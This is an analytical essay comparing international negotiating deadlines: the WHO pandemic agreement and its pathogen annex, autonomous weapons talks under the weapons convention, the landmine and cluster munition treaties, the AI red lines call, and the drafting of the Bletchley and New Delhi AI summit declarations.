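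Missing the deadline changed nobody's legal position, but the extra year of talks did produce a text. According to *The Pandemic Agreement is Adopted* (Greenup and Morich, 2025), delegates cleared the remaining articles one by one in April 2025, worked for more than 24 hours at the end, and suspended the session at about nine on a Saturday morning with one dispute left. Some countries wanted the sharing of manufacturing know-how to be strictly voluntary, and others wanted a way to compel it. Four days later, delegates settled on a footnote defining the phrase "as mutually agreed". The nearly circular definition is "willingly undertaken and on mutually agreed terms", without prejudice to other international obligations.

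(The extra time may not deserve all the credit. The United States had announced that it was leaving the WHO and took no part in the 2025 sessions. Some observers told Greenup and Morich's story differently, as one in which the American absence and cuts to health funding made the remaining delegations more willing to compromise.)

Slovakia then forced a committee vote, which the agreement won by 124 to 0 with 11 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025. No country can sign it yet because negotiators left the working details of one article to an annex, which must be adopted before the agreement opens for signature (WHO, 2025). The agreement will then take effect 30 days after 60 countries have ratified it, according to Xinhua's *WHO chief calls for deal on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system* (2026).

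The annex concerns an exchange between countries that find dangerous pathogens and companies that use them to develop vaccines, tests and drugs. The companies need samples and genetic sequences quickly. Richer countries bought up the early COVID-19 vaccines, so the countries that supply samples and sequences want a guaranteed share of the products. A country loses most of its bargaining power once it hands over a sequence, which makes the timing of the companies' obligations very important.

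Buder (2026) describes the two main proposals in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*. Under the African countries' model, supplying countries keep control of samples and raw data, and users accept binding obligations early. The EU's model connects existing laboratories and databases through common rules, with more than one kind of access. Both models include binding contracts, but the EU and other industrialised countries fear that strict contracts from the first stage of research would slow it and drive companies to get pathogens elsewhere.

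The Assembly had asked for the annex by May 2026. Shortly before that date, the Independent Panel, a group that campaigns for better pandemic preparedness, pointed out in *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) that member states had worked to the last hour and reached agreement in both 2024 and 2025. This time they worked to the last session without reaching agreement, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year.

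As of late 2026, nine rounds of talks on the annex since July 2025 have ended without agreement, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026), although the Brazilian co-chair reported considerable progress on both access and benefits after the November round. More rounds will follow in January, February and March, and the new target is the Assembly of May 2027. That Assembly will also elect the WHO's next head, and Patnaik (2026), in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, expects the campaign to influence the talks.

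The new deadline doesn't seem to worry negotiators. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that, after the September round, a few delegations said there was no reason to rush, given the stakes. They may be right about the stakes, but one would also expect this attitude from negotiators who have seen the Assembly grant two one-year extensions.

### Did postponement save the agreement?

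The two delays should be judged differently. The 2024 extension kept the whole agreement under negotiation, and a year later negotiators had agreed on wording for subjects that had been in dispute for years. The extension seems to have been useful, although the American absence qualifies that judgment.

In 2025, governments met the May deadline by moving the details, the hardest part of the negotiations, to an annex to be finished later. If they had insisted on finishing everything first, they would very likely have adopted nothing, since nine further rounds of talks haven't been enough to complete the annex. Defenders of the split can also argue that it gave the annex talks a starting point, because the agreement already puts access and benefits "on an equal footing" and commits participating manufacturers to share a percentage of their production during a pandemic. Health Policy Watch's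 *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’* reported that Pakistan accused some governments at the May 2026 Assembly of trying to hollow out the article containing these commitments, which suggests that the article has at least some substance.

However, the agreement binds no one. More than eighteen months after its adoption, no government has signed it and no date has been set for signing. If a pandemic began tomorrow, governments would have only the Assembly's request to apply it voluntarily.

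In 1993, trade negotiators dropped films and the rest of the package went ahead. Health negotiators postponed the pathogen system but made signature of the whole agreement conditional on it. This condition protects the countries that care most about sharing benefits, because nobody can have the rest of the agreement without the annex. It also means that postponing the hardest issue delayed the whole agreement, even though the adoption ceremony took place on time.

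### What separates the cases, and where AI fits

| Deadline | Who could move it | What a miss changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uruguay Round, December 1990 | The negotiators | Little at once | Talks extended |
| Uruguay Round, December 1993 | US Congress | The promise of a yes-or-no vote lapsed | Agreement, without films, aircraft or steel |
| Doha Round, mid-2007 | US Congress | The promise of a yes-or-no vote lapsed | No agreement |
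| Pandemic agreement, May 2024 | WHO member states | No legal change | Extended; adopted in May 2025 |
| Pathogen annex, May 2026 | WHO member states | The agreement stayed closed to signature | Extended to May 2027 |

Five deadlines are too few for statistical analysis, and they differ in many ways. But a date controlled by someone outside the talks can't be enough to produce a deal, because the Doha talks had one too. In the 1993 trade talks, countries that stayed out also faced a bad outcome, two dominant parties could settle most of the terms, and the remaining issues could be dropped without losing the rest of the deal. The number of parties matters less than how many have both the power and a reason to block a deal. The health regulations, for example, have 196 parties, and governments still amended them on the last day.

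Very few AI deadlines have a comparable outside force behind them. The closest are the dates in the EU's AI Act after which regulators can penalise companies, but these put pressure on companies to comply with an existing law rather than on governments to agree on a new one. Governments negotiating over AI face no equivalent to the expiry of US fast-track trade authority. Leaders who fail to agree at one AI summit can try again at the next, much as health ministers can at the next World Health Assembly.

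Governments could create such a deadline by attaching an AI agreement to something valuable that expires, such as a trade concession or a licence to buy advanced chips. The Uruguay Round suggests that this could work where the parties are already close to agreement. It also suggests that the arrangement would benefit whoever controls the expiry date, because they can demand something in return for extending it. The countries with the least to offer would be in the position of India and Pakistan on 14 December 1993.

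## The 2026 target for a treaty on autonomous weapons

In July 2023 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on governments to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. It would ban weapons that work without human control and that no army could use lawfully, and it would regulate other autonomous weapons. In October he repeated the call with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war.

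The 2026 target was a soft deadline. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, who had jointly called for a treaty by that year, could not make governments negotiate, and reluctant states would lose nothing they valued if the deadline passed. But the date did coincide with the next review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which was due in 2026.

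### The expert group and its draft

The Convention's members had been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014, at first informally and then in an expert group that they set up in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. (The name is a little misleading. The people in the room speak for governments, and any member can take part.)

In November 2023, a month after the joint appeal, the members gave this group a new mandate. According to the United Nations record of the decision, the group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging what kind of instrument. Diplomats use "instrument" for both treaties and non-binding texts, so the result might not be legally binding. The group was to meet for ten days a year and report to the Review Conference in 2026.

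Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, complained in *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* that members had committed themselves to this low ambition for three years. The complaint was fair, because governments could not finish a treaty by December 2026 if they could not start negotiating until that November. They had in effect missed the target within weeks of the joint appeal, and the most they could still do in 2026 was agree to start negotiating.

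The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a working draft in August 2024 and kept revising it. No state had to adopt the final version, as Stop Killer Robots noted, but the draft gave governments something specific to support. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to use it as the basis for negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during a single week of talks in March 2026, after a group of African states joined.

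The chair also used the mandate's expiry to hurry delegations. He told them it would end in 2026 and urged them not to bring new ideas, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks.

Meanwhile, the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year. In 2023, 164 states supported the first one in committee. The 2025 resolution, which asked the expert group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation", got 156 votes, and the 2026 one got the support of 163 states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The resolutions had majority support from the start, and the size of that majority barely changed. They are not binding, and voting for one is a weaker commitment than promising to negotiate a treaty.

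The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, the last day of its last session. In den Bosch presented it the following week at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference (automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, confirms that the laws of war apply to these weapons, requires human judgement and control, and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. The American delegate said that agreement on a description had "long eluded us".

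Several governments were less happy about the last week. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Brazil's delegate said that, unlike every earlier version, the final one didn't mention the need for these weapons to be reliable and predictable, or for people to be able to trace how they were used. The final version's language on prohibitions was also weaker.

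This is fairly direct evidence of what a deadline can do under a consensus rule. The end of the mandate probably helped delegations finish a text, but it also rewarded those that saved their objections for the final week, when the others had to choose between accepting a thinner report and ending three years of work without one.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

On 22 October, before the Geneva talks, 50 states including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany called for a strict negotiating mandate. The Irish-led plan was to hold three sessions in 2027, 25 days in total, and send a draft protocol (an additional treaty attached to the Convention) to that year's annual meeting. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding text, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

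Russia and the United States both wanted to keep talking, but only Russia ruled out new rules in principle. At the September meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for any new restriction, pointed to the weapons' advantages, and wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions". The American delegate asked for more time, more sessions a year, and more work on how existing law applies. During the conference, the US preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

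The conference opened on Monday 16 November with a dispute over whether observers, including the European Union, could speak. The day before, Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU* (2026) had reported that diplomats expected Russia to object to this and that the objection could delay the real discussion by a day or more. Russia then blocked the agenda (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). When a conference lasts five days and any member can stop it, an argument about procedure also uses up time that supporters of a treaty need.

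About halfway through the week, campaigners counted 98 states as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* mentions only the first group. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty and wanted governments to negotiate it within one year.

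The talks ran past their scheduled end on Friday evening, and negotiators were considering a non-binding deal, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that they worked through the night and stopped just before 5 a.m. on Saturday. The expert group got a new mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide only after the drafting whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

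Løvold writes that Russia refused to accept "negotiate", but the conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, did not name the countries that objected. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the United States objected on the last night, because under a consensus rule a government that dislikes a text can stay quiet while another blocks it.

But a mandate to "elaborate" can lead to a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and in 2024 it adopted the resulting treaty. The word "convention" in that mandate settled that the result would be binding, while the word "instrument" in the Geneva mandate leaves that open. "Instrument" was already in the 2023 mandate, and treaty supporters failed to replace it with a stronger word.

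### A step forward or a failure

The Swiss government's view that the outcome was a significant step forward has some merit. As Thöni pointed out, the consensus rule had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. The new mandate covers a whole instrument rather than elements of one, so the group should have a complete document in 2028. According to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre* (2026), Thöni expects negotiators to work out which weapons the laws of war allow states to ban and which they can only regulate.

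The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The text supports its complaint on both legal force and timing. The members postponed the question that divides them, whether the rules will be legally binding, until after two more years of drafting, and they will still need consensus to settle it.

The second reading is the relevant one for the 2026 target. Guterres and Spoljaric, who had renewed their appeal in August, asked for a finished treaty. Governments ended the year with a mandate to draft a text, and even the most hopeful timetable now puts a decision in 2028. The Swiss reading defends the conference's result by comparing it with the likely alternative, which was deadlock and no mandate.

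The Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) reports that after the talks failed, Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, urged frustrated governments to take the issue to another assembly. Governments have done this with two other weapons.

### How the landmine and cluster munition treaties met their dates

In May 1996 members of the same Convention finished revising its rules on landmines. They restricted the use of anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off by stepping on them, but didn't ban them. That October, Canada hosted a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted a ban. At the end, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them to come back and sign a treaty by December 1997. He had no treaty text and had not consulted most of them.

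Governments met the deadline for the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Austria wrote a draft, and supporters worked on it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels. Governments had to endorse the aim of a ban before they could participate fully in the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, where the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States attended and asked for changes, including an exception for its mines in Korea. The other governments refused, and the US did not join the treaty. On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 states signed it in Ottawa.

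Norway repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode when they land, and these kill people later. In November 2006 the Convention's members failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate about cluster munitions. In February 2007, 46 governments met in Oslo and committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008. They adopted the text in Dublin in May 2008, and 94 states signed it in December.

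(The Convention's members carried on with their own talks on cluster munitions, and in 2011 they failed to agree even on a much weaker protocol that the United States supported.)

These dates were no more binding than the one Guterres set. No law was due to expire in December 1997, and Canada could have postponed the ceremony. Axworthy's date was credible because the hosts were willing to sign with whoever came. A government that disliked the text could stay away but couldn't stop the others from signing, so it gained nothing by holding out. A government that wanted to influence the treaty had only fourteen months to do so.

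The hosts paid for this in membership. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty.

| Subject | Decision rule | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines | Two-thirds majority if needed | December 1997 | Treaty on time, without the US, Russia or China |
| Cluster munitions | Two-thirds majority if needed | End of 2008 | Treaty on time, without the US, Russia or China |
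| Autonomous weapons | Consensus of 128 states | 2026 | Mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 |
| AI red lines | None specified | End of 2026 | No agreement by early December 2026 |

### Did the treaties change what armies do?

Members of the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions have mostly complied. They have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled landmines, although Greece and Ukraine missed their deadlines. By the end of 2023, they had also destroyed all their declared stockpiles of cluster munitions. Recorded casualties from mines and leftover explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, but have since risen above 6,000 a year. Many of these casualties were in countries outside the landmine treaty or were caused by mines that armed groups made themselves.

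Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some members have left the treaties banning cluster munitions and landmines. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia and said they needed mines to deter it. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership of the landmine treaty, although the treaty has no procedure for this.

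These withdrawals weaken the case that a treaty can work without the great powers. The states that left had given up a weapon that a dangerous neighbour kept, which was a small sacrifice while the danger seemed remote. The landmine treaty has survived, with about 160 states still in it. But the states that left had the strongest military reason to want mines, and their behaviour is the best test of whether a ban restrains anyone.

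Supporters reply that a ban also affects states outside it, because it makes a weapon disreputable. Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) argues this at length. American policy on anti-personnel mines gives the argument some support. In 2014 the Obama administration restricted their use to the Korean peninsula, and the Biden administration returned to this policy in 2022 after President Trump dropped it. The legal trade in these mines has almost disappeared, and far fewer countries make them than in the 1990s.

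This evidence has two weaknesses. The United States stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty banning them, so some of the change in the conduct of countries outside the treaties had other causes, or at least began earlier. The restraint also weakened when the weapons became useful. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines across Ukraine, and the US sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Still, the treaties have probably made countries outside them more reluctant to use these weapons, especially where they had little need for them.

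Autonomous weapons look like a harder case. Armies in the 1990s regarded anti-personnel mines as an old and fairly minor weapon, while many now regard autonomy as central to the next war. Autonomy is also harder to detect. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that needs a human's permission to fire may look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the need for permission.

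At the September meeting, Singapore's delegate argued for waiting, saying that a binding treaty that left out the states with significant capabilities would "hardly be considered effective". Supporters of a treaty can answer that waiting lets those states decide whether there are any rules. Germany's delegate wanted a meaningful instrument but called the Convention the right place to work on it.

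### The call for AI red lines

Another target for 2026 covered AI much more broadly. In September 2025, during the General Assembly's opening week, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to reach a political agreement, with strong means of enforcement, by the end of 2026 on what AI systems must never do and what people must never use them for. The organisers' examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human oversight.

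With less than four weeks left, governments have reached no such agreement, whether in New Delhi, at the UN's dialogue in July or between the US and China. The closest result may be *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a joint statement that several heads of state issued in September 2026. The statement falls well short of an enforceable agreement, and it's unclear whether the 2025 campaign contributed much to it.

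The signatories may have helped make the idea of red lines familiar, though this is hard to measure. But they picked a date without a host government, a draft or a meeting where anyone would have to say yes or no. Axworthy's invitation had no draft either, but Canada had the staff and money to organise the work, and it was asking for a ban on one kind of weapon. The red lines campaign left governments to choose the prohibitions, so they would have had to agree on what to ban before negotiating the terms.

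### The date, the consensus rule or the disagreement

The soft date can't be the main reason governments failed to agree on an autonomous weapons treaty, since the landmine date was soft too. A firmer date would not have helped much under the consensus rule. Russia was content with the existing law, so it would have lost little if the conference had ended with nothing. At four in the morning, the deadline put pressure mostly on the treaty's supporters, who had more to lose because the expert group's mandate was ending and they had no other forum ready.

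(Not all of them felt it equally. In September, Panama's delegate doubted that a group without a negotiating mandate was worth keeping, and proposed cutting its meetings to five days at most if it merely repeated the old one.)

The consensus rule explains why there was no negotiating mandate. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 of the Convention's 128 members would have been enough, and campaigners counted 98 states in favour or open to the idea. Some of the 98 may not belong to the Convention, and some that were only open might have voted no, but supporters could have lost twelve of them and still won.

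But the consensus rule doesn't explain everything, because members can reach consensus when none would lose much by agreeing. In 1995 the same Convention's members agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban later. The expert group also finished its report by consensus in September.

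At least one state whose agreement was needed preferred no new binding rules on autonomous weapons to any on offer. So there was probably no binding treaty that all 128 states would have accepted, and a better date or more talks wouldn't have changed that. Voting would have allowed the willing states to begin, but it wouldn't have made Russia or the United States join.

The United States and Russia may still both be able to accept a non-binding text, since the American delegate talked about what it would take "to develop an instrument" and Russia accepted a mandate to elaborate one. If nothing changes, a non-binding text seems the most likely result in 2028, though a war or a serious accident could change governments' minds before then.

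States that want a binding treaty could leave the Convention's talks before then, and the landmine case suggests that they could set a date and meet it. It's less clear how many would leave. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate, but its delegate warned against moving the talks outside the Convention. The 98 states that campaigners counted have not all promised to follow Austria or Mexico to another forum.

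Governments that want a treaty could also stay in the current talks until 2028 and then take the draft to the General Assembly. Governments did this with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly, which adopted it five days later by 154 votes to 3. Russia and China abstained, and China joined in 2020.

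## How summit declarations are settled before leaders arrive

The hosts of the landmine treaty met their deadline partly because they were willing to sign with whoever came. But when a host wants rival powers to endorse one document, its officials have to find out beforehand what each government will accept, and the leaders usually have nothing left to negotiate when they arrive. Britain prepared the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023 this way, and India did the same for New Delhi in February 2026. Drafts of both declarations became public, so outsiders can see what changed and when.

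### Drafting the Bletchley Declaration

Matt Clifford, a British technology investor, was Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's sherpa for the Bletchley summit. In a ChinaTalk interview a few months later (*Matt Clifford*), he said he had worked on the summit for only ten weeks beforehand. The British government decided early that it had to invite China, because talks on governing AI would not be credible without it. Heren (2023) reported in *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row* that the invitation became public on 19 September, during a row over an alleged Chinese spy in the British parliament. Clifford and his colleagues went to Beijing and found Chinese officials much more willing to talk than they had expected.

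Sunak's advisers also travelled to Brussels and Washington to settle the wording, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. They had a near-final draft by 16 October and aimed to finish it by 25 October, according to Milligan and Deutsch's (2023) *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. On 26 October the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, said that China had accepted the invitation but that Britain would "wait to see everyone who actually turns up" (James and Muvija M, Reuters). Chen and Goh, also of Reuters, learned only on 30 October, from two sources, that China would send Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology.

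China's acceptance became public the day after officials had hoped to settle the final wording. This timing is consistent with China wanting to see the text before agreeing to attend, but it may have decided earlier and announced the decision late.

The UK government (2023) released the declaration on 1 November, while its technology secretary was still opening the summit and a day before the national leaders met. Presidents Biden and Macron did not attend, according to GZERO Media's *Everybody wants to regulate AI*, but the United States and France endorsed the text. The wording therefore can't have come from the leaders' meeting.

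### What the drafters changed and what was new

The draft of 16 October warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models. In the final version the harm is "serious, even catastrophic" and comes from "the most significant capabilities". Drafters also replaced "dangerous" with "harmful" in the passages on what AI developers should do.

Negotiators made a larger change to the passage on losing control of AI. The draft described systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which suggests a system that misunderstands its instructions more than one that seeks power. The two versions don't show which government asked for this change. But the final text kept the word "catastrophic", which Sunak had been pushing for.

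Much of the rest was familiar. The G20, whose members include the US and China, had endorsed principles for human-centred and trustworthy AI in 2019, and most of the Bletchley sentences about inclusion, fairness and sustainable development would have fitted there. The new content is in a few places:

- The countries recognised that the most capable general-purpose models, which they called frontier AI, could cause catastrophic harm, either deliberately or by accident.
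- They said that the developers of these models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing.
- They resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.
- They planned to meet again in 2024.

Researchers already knew all of this, but the American and Chinese governments' joint endorsement was new, and it came two weeks after the US tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Bill Drexel, an analyst at an American military think tank, who thought it a mistake to conclude that the two countries were coming together on AI. Drexel also took Wu's statement in the speech that all nations have the right to develop and use AI as a complaint about the chip restrictions.

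### Announcements timed for the summit

A fixed summit date also prompts governments to make announcements that need nobody else's consent. On 30 October, two days before the summit, Biden signed an executive order on AI. Axios' *AI executive order expected Monday* (2023) noted that the order's release was timed just before Vice President Harris travelled to Britain. The G7 countries published a code of conduct for AI companies on the same day Biden signed the order.

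In July, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* had already said that the administration was developing the executive order, so the summit at most determined the week in which Biden signed it. The G7 code came out of talks that had begun in May and had their own end-of-year target.

Harris brought more announcements to London, which the White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) lists. They differ a good deal in how much they could owe to the date:

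- **Draft rules for the US government's own use of AI.** The White House had promised these in May for that summer, so they were late.
- **A declaration on military uses of AI.** The US had published it in February. Harris announced that 31 more countries had endorsed it. The summit didn't produce the text, but officials collecting endorsements may well have found a date useful.
- **More than $200 million from ten foundations for AI in the public interest.** The foundations could have announced this at any time.
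- **A US AI Safety Institute.** This is the likeliest to owe something to the summit, since Sunak had announced a British institute of the same name a week earlier.

The British government did the same in its report to the UK Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which includes a £100 million fund for AI in the life sciences and £118 million for AI skills. Counting everything announced in the week of a summit as a result of the summit will greatly overestimate its effect.

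### The New Delhi declaration

India had its wording ready even earlier. The Council of the EU circulated a draft of 10 February 2026 that was already labelled "revised". The final text, which the Embassy of India, Belgrade, reproduces in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), corrects the draft's spelling and grammar but changes nothing of substance. NDTV had also reported the theme, India's "AI for All" approach, before the summit began, according to its *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision* (2026).

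The leaders gathered on 19 February, the summit closed on the 20th, and India announced the declaration on the 21st, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The text had been ready for eleven days by then, so India was probably waiting for endorsements. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) gives the first count as 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and IFAD (a UN fund for farming in poor countries). The Indian embassy's copy lists 89 endorsers because it includes Bangladesh, one of the three countries that joined late.

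About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), so roughly thirty attended without endorsing the text, at least at first. Those that endorsed it included the United States, which had refused to join the previous year's declaration in Paris, as well as China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran.

Governments that are enemies can endorse the same declaration if it commits them to nothing. The participants "take note of" a charter on wider access to AI, a collection of successful AI applications for other countries to copy, a network of scientific institutions and a playbook on training workers. They "recognize" a shared library of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text but never in the Bletchley Declaration, perhaps because nobody in 2023 thought it was necessary.

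### The two declarations clause by clause

| | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Names at first publication | 28 countries and the EU | 86 countries, the EU and IFAD |
| Danger | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "potential security aspects" |
| What governments undertake | To cooperate on identifying risks, build their own risk-based policies and support a research network | To foster shared understanding and continue cooperating |
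| Dates for future action | Meet again in 2024 | None |
| Who has a particular responsibility | Developers of frontier AI | Nobody |
| Means of checking | Encouragement to developers to be open about their plans; nothing for governments | None |
| Specific projects | Research network | Several platforms, playbooks and sets of principles, all optional |

The Bletchley wording gives governments many ways to avoid firm commitments. They will act "as appropriate", through "existing international fora", in ways that "may differ based on national circumstances". The plan to meet again in 2024, which governments carried out in Seoul that May, is the only undertaking in either declaration that an outsider could easily check.

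Still, the Bletchley declaration has more substance than the New Delhi one. Its signatories named a danger, said which companies were chiefly responsible for preventing it, and set themselves an agenda. The New Delhi declaration doesn't contain the words "risk" or "safety". It is better on practical help for countries without much computing power, which the Bletchley declaration covers in a sentence or two. A government that cares mainly about access to AI might reasonably prefer the New Delhi text, although any actual access would have to come from the voluntary projects.

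### Breadth against depth

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal described the underlying problem in a 1980 study of fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic. Under his "law of the least ambitious program", the parties will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic of them accepts if all the important parties have to agree and each judges the proposal only on its own merits.

Some invented numbers show what this does to a declaration. Suppose 90 governments would accept a text that asks each of them for 1 unit of change in what they do. Thirty of them would go as far as 5 units, and ten of those would go as far as 12. If all signers comply, the three possible texts produce

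90 × 1 = 90, 30 × 5 = 150 and 10 × 12 = 120

units of change. The text with the most names produces the least change, and the most demanding text isn't the best one either. If officials insist on having all 90 names, they can only choose the first text.

But governments do not matter equally to frontier AI, so counting them as equals is misleading. If the United States and China are among those that will accept only 1 unit, a demanding text without them may achieve less than a weak one that includes them. This is the argument for what Clifford calls the "thin" global layer at Bletchley, which he contrasts with a thicker layer of cooperation among Western governments. The summit had both. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed to a plan for testing new models. China did not join it, although Wu attended closed meetings that day, according to *Rival powers agree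 that AI poses new risks* (2023).

Underdal's two conditions also suggest two ways to deal with a reluctant party. Organisers can go ahead without it, as the landmine campaigners did, or link the proposal to something else that party wants, as trade negotiators do. Summit hosts have rarely tried such linking with AI.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states may keep most of their agreements because the agreements ask so little. They were replying to scholars who had observed that states mostly comply even when nobody punishes violations, and who had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his colleagues measured the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A deeper agreement usually gives a state more to gain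 by cheating while the others comply, so it needs more enforcement.

The two AI declarations aren't good evidence for the trade-off between the number of signers and the amount of content. The New Delhi declaration had three times as many signers as the Bletchley one and much less content, but by then the US had a new administration that disliked talk of AI safety. India also had different priorities from Britain. The New Delhi text might have been just as thin with 28 signers.

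In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan showed that the trade-off between wide membership and deep commitments arises when every member has to accept the same level of policy. If an agreement lets members take on different obligations, adding a reluctant state needn't weaken the others' commitments. A declaration with one wording for everybody doesn't allow this flexibility, but a summit can provide it by offering several texts at once.

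### Whether a shallow text leads to a deeper one

Defenders of thin declarations call them a first step, and their best example is the ozone treaties. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research but not to cut any chemical. Two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve production of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, and in 1990 they decided to end it by 2000.

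The Vienna Convention may have helped governments reach a later protocol, but other things changed as well. British scientists published their discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole two months after governments adopted the convention, and chemical companies made progress on substitutes. The governments in Vienna had also scheduled negotiations on a specific protocol, with 1987 as the target, while those at Bletchley scheduled only another meeting.

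Clifford makes a more modest claim, that it is worth getting a rival's agreement in writing while the rival is willing to give it. He said China had reasons to talk in late 2023, because it felt well behind in AI and American chip restrictions seemed to be working. A few months later its confidence had recovered, and he doubted that Britain could have got the same thin text in May 2024. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider, objected that Bletchley was an easy case, because acknowledging that a technology is important is much easier than agreeing to limit it, and Clifford accepted the point.

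The Seoul summit, held that same May, provides a partial test. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would count as severe, with proposals to follow before the Paris summit. China took part in Seoul but did not sign this statement. That fits Clifford's view that the moment had passed, but it fits Underdal's law equally well, since the Seoul text was more demanding.

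After that, the texts stopped getting deeper. The Paris declaration of February 2025 set no thresholds, and by the New Delhi summit, governments had dropped the subject of catastrophic harm. The first-step argument could still be right, because the ozone case took five years and Bletchley was only three years ago. But a first step should at least make the second easier, and the later declarations show little sign of this. If Bletchley led to anything deeper, it was in the work on testing and scientific assessment that began alongside the declaration.

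### A binding convention with one ratification

The Council of Europe instead negotiated a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Its 46 member states drafted the text with the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan and several other countries, along with 68 representatives of civil society, universities, companies and international organisations, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*. China was not involved. A committee began preparatory work in 2019, and ministers adopted the text in May 2024.

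The signing ceremony took place on 5 September 2024 at a meeting of justice ministers in Vilnius. Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU signed that day. Irish Tech News reported that Marija Pejčinović Burić, then head of the Council of Europe, hoped ratifications would follow "quickly".

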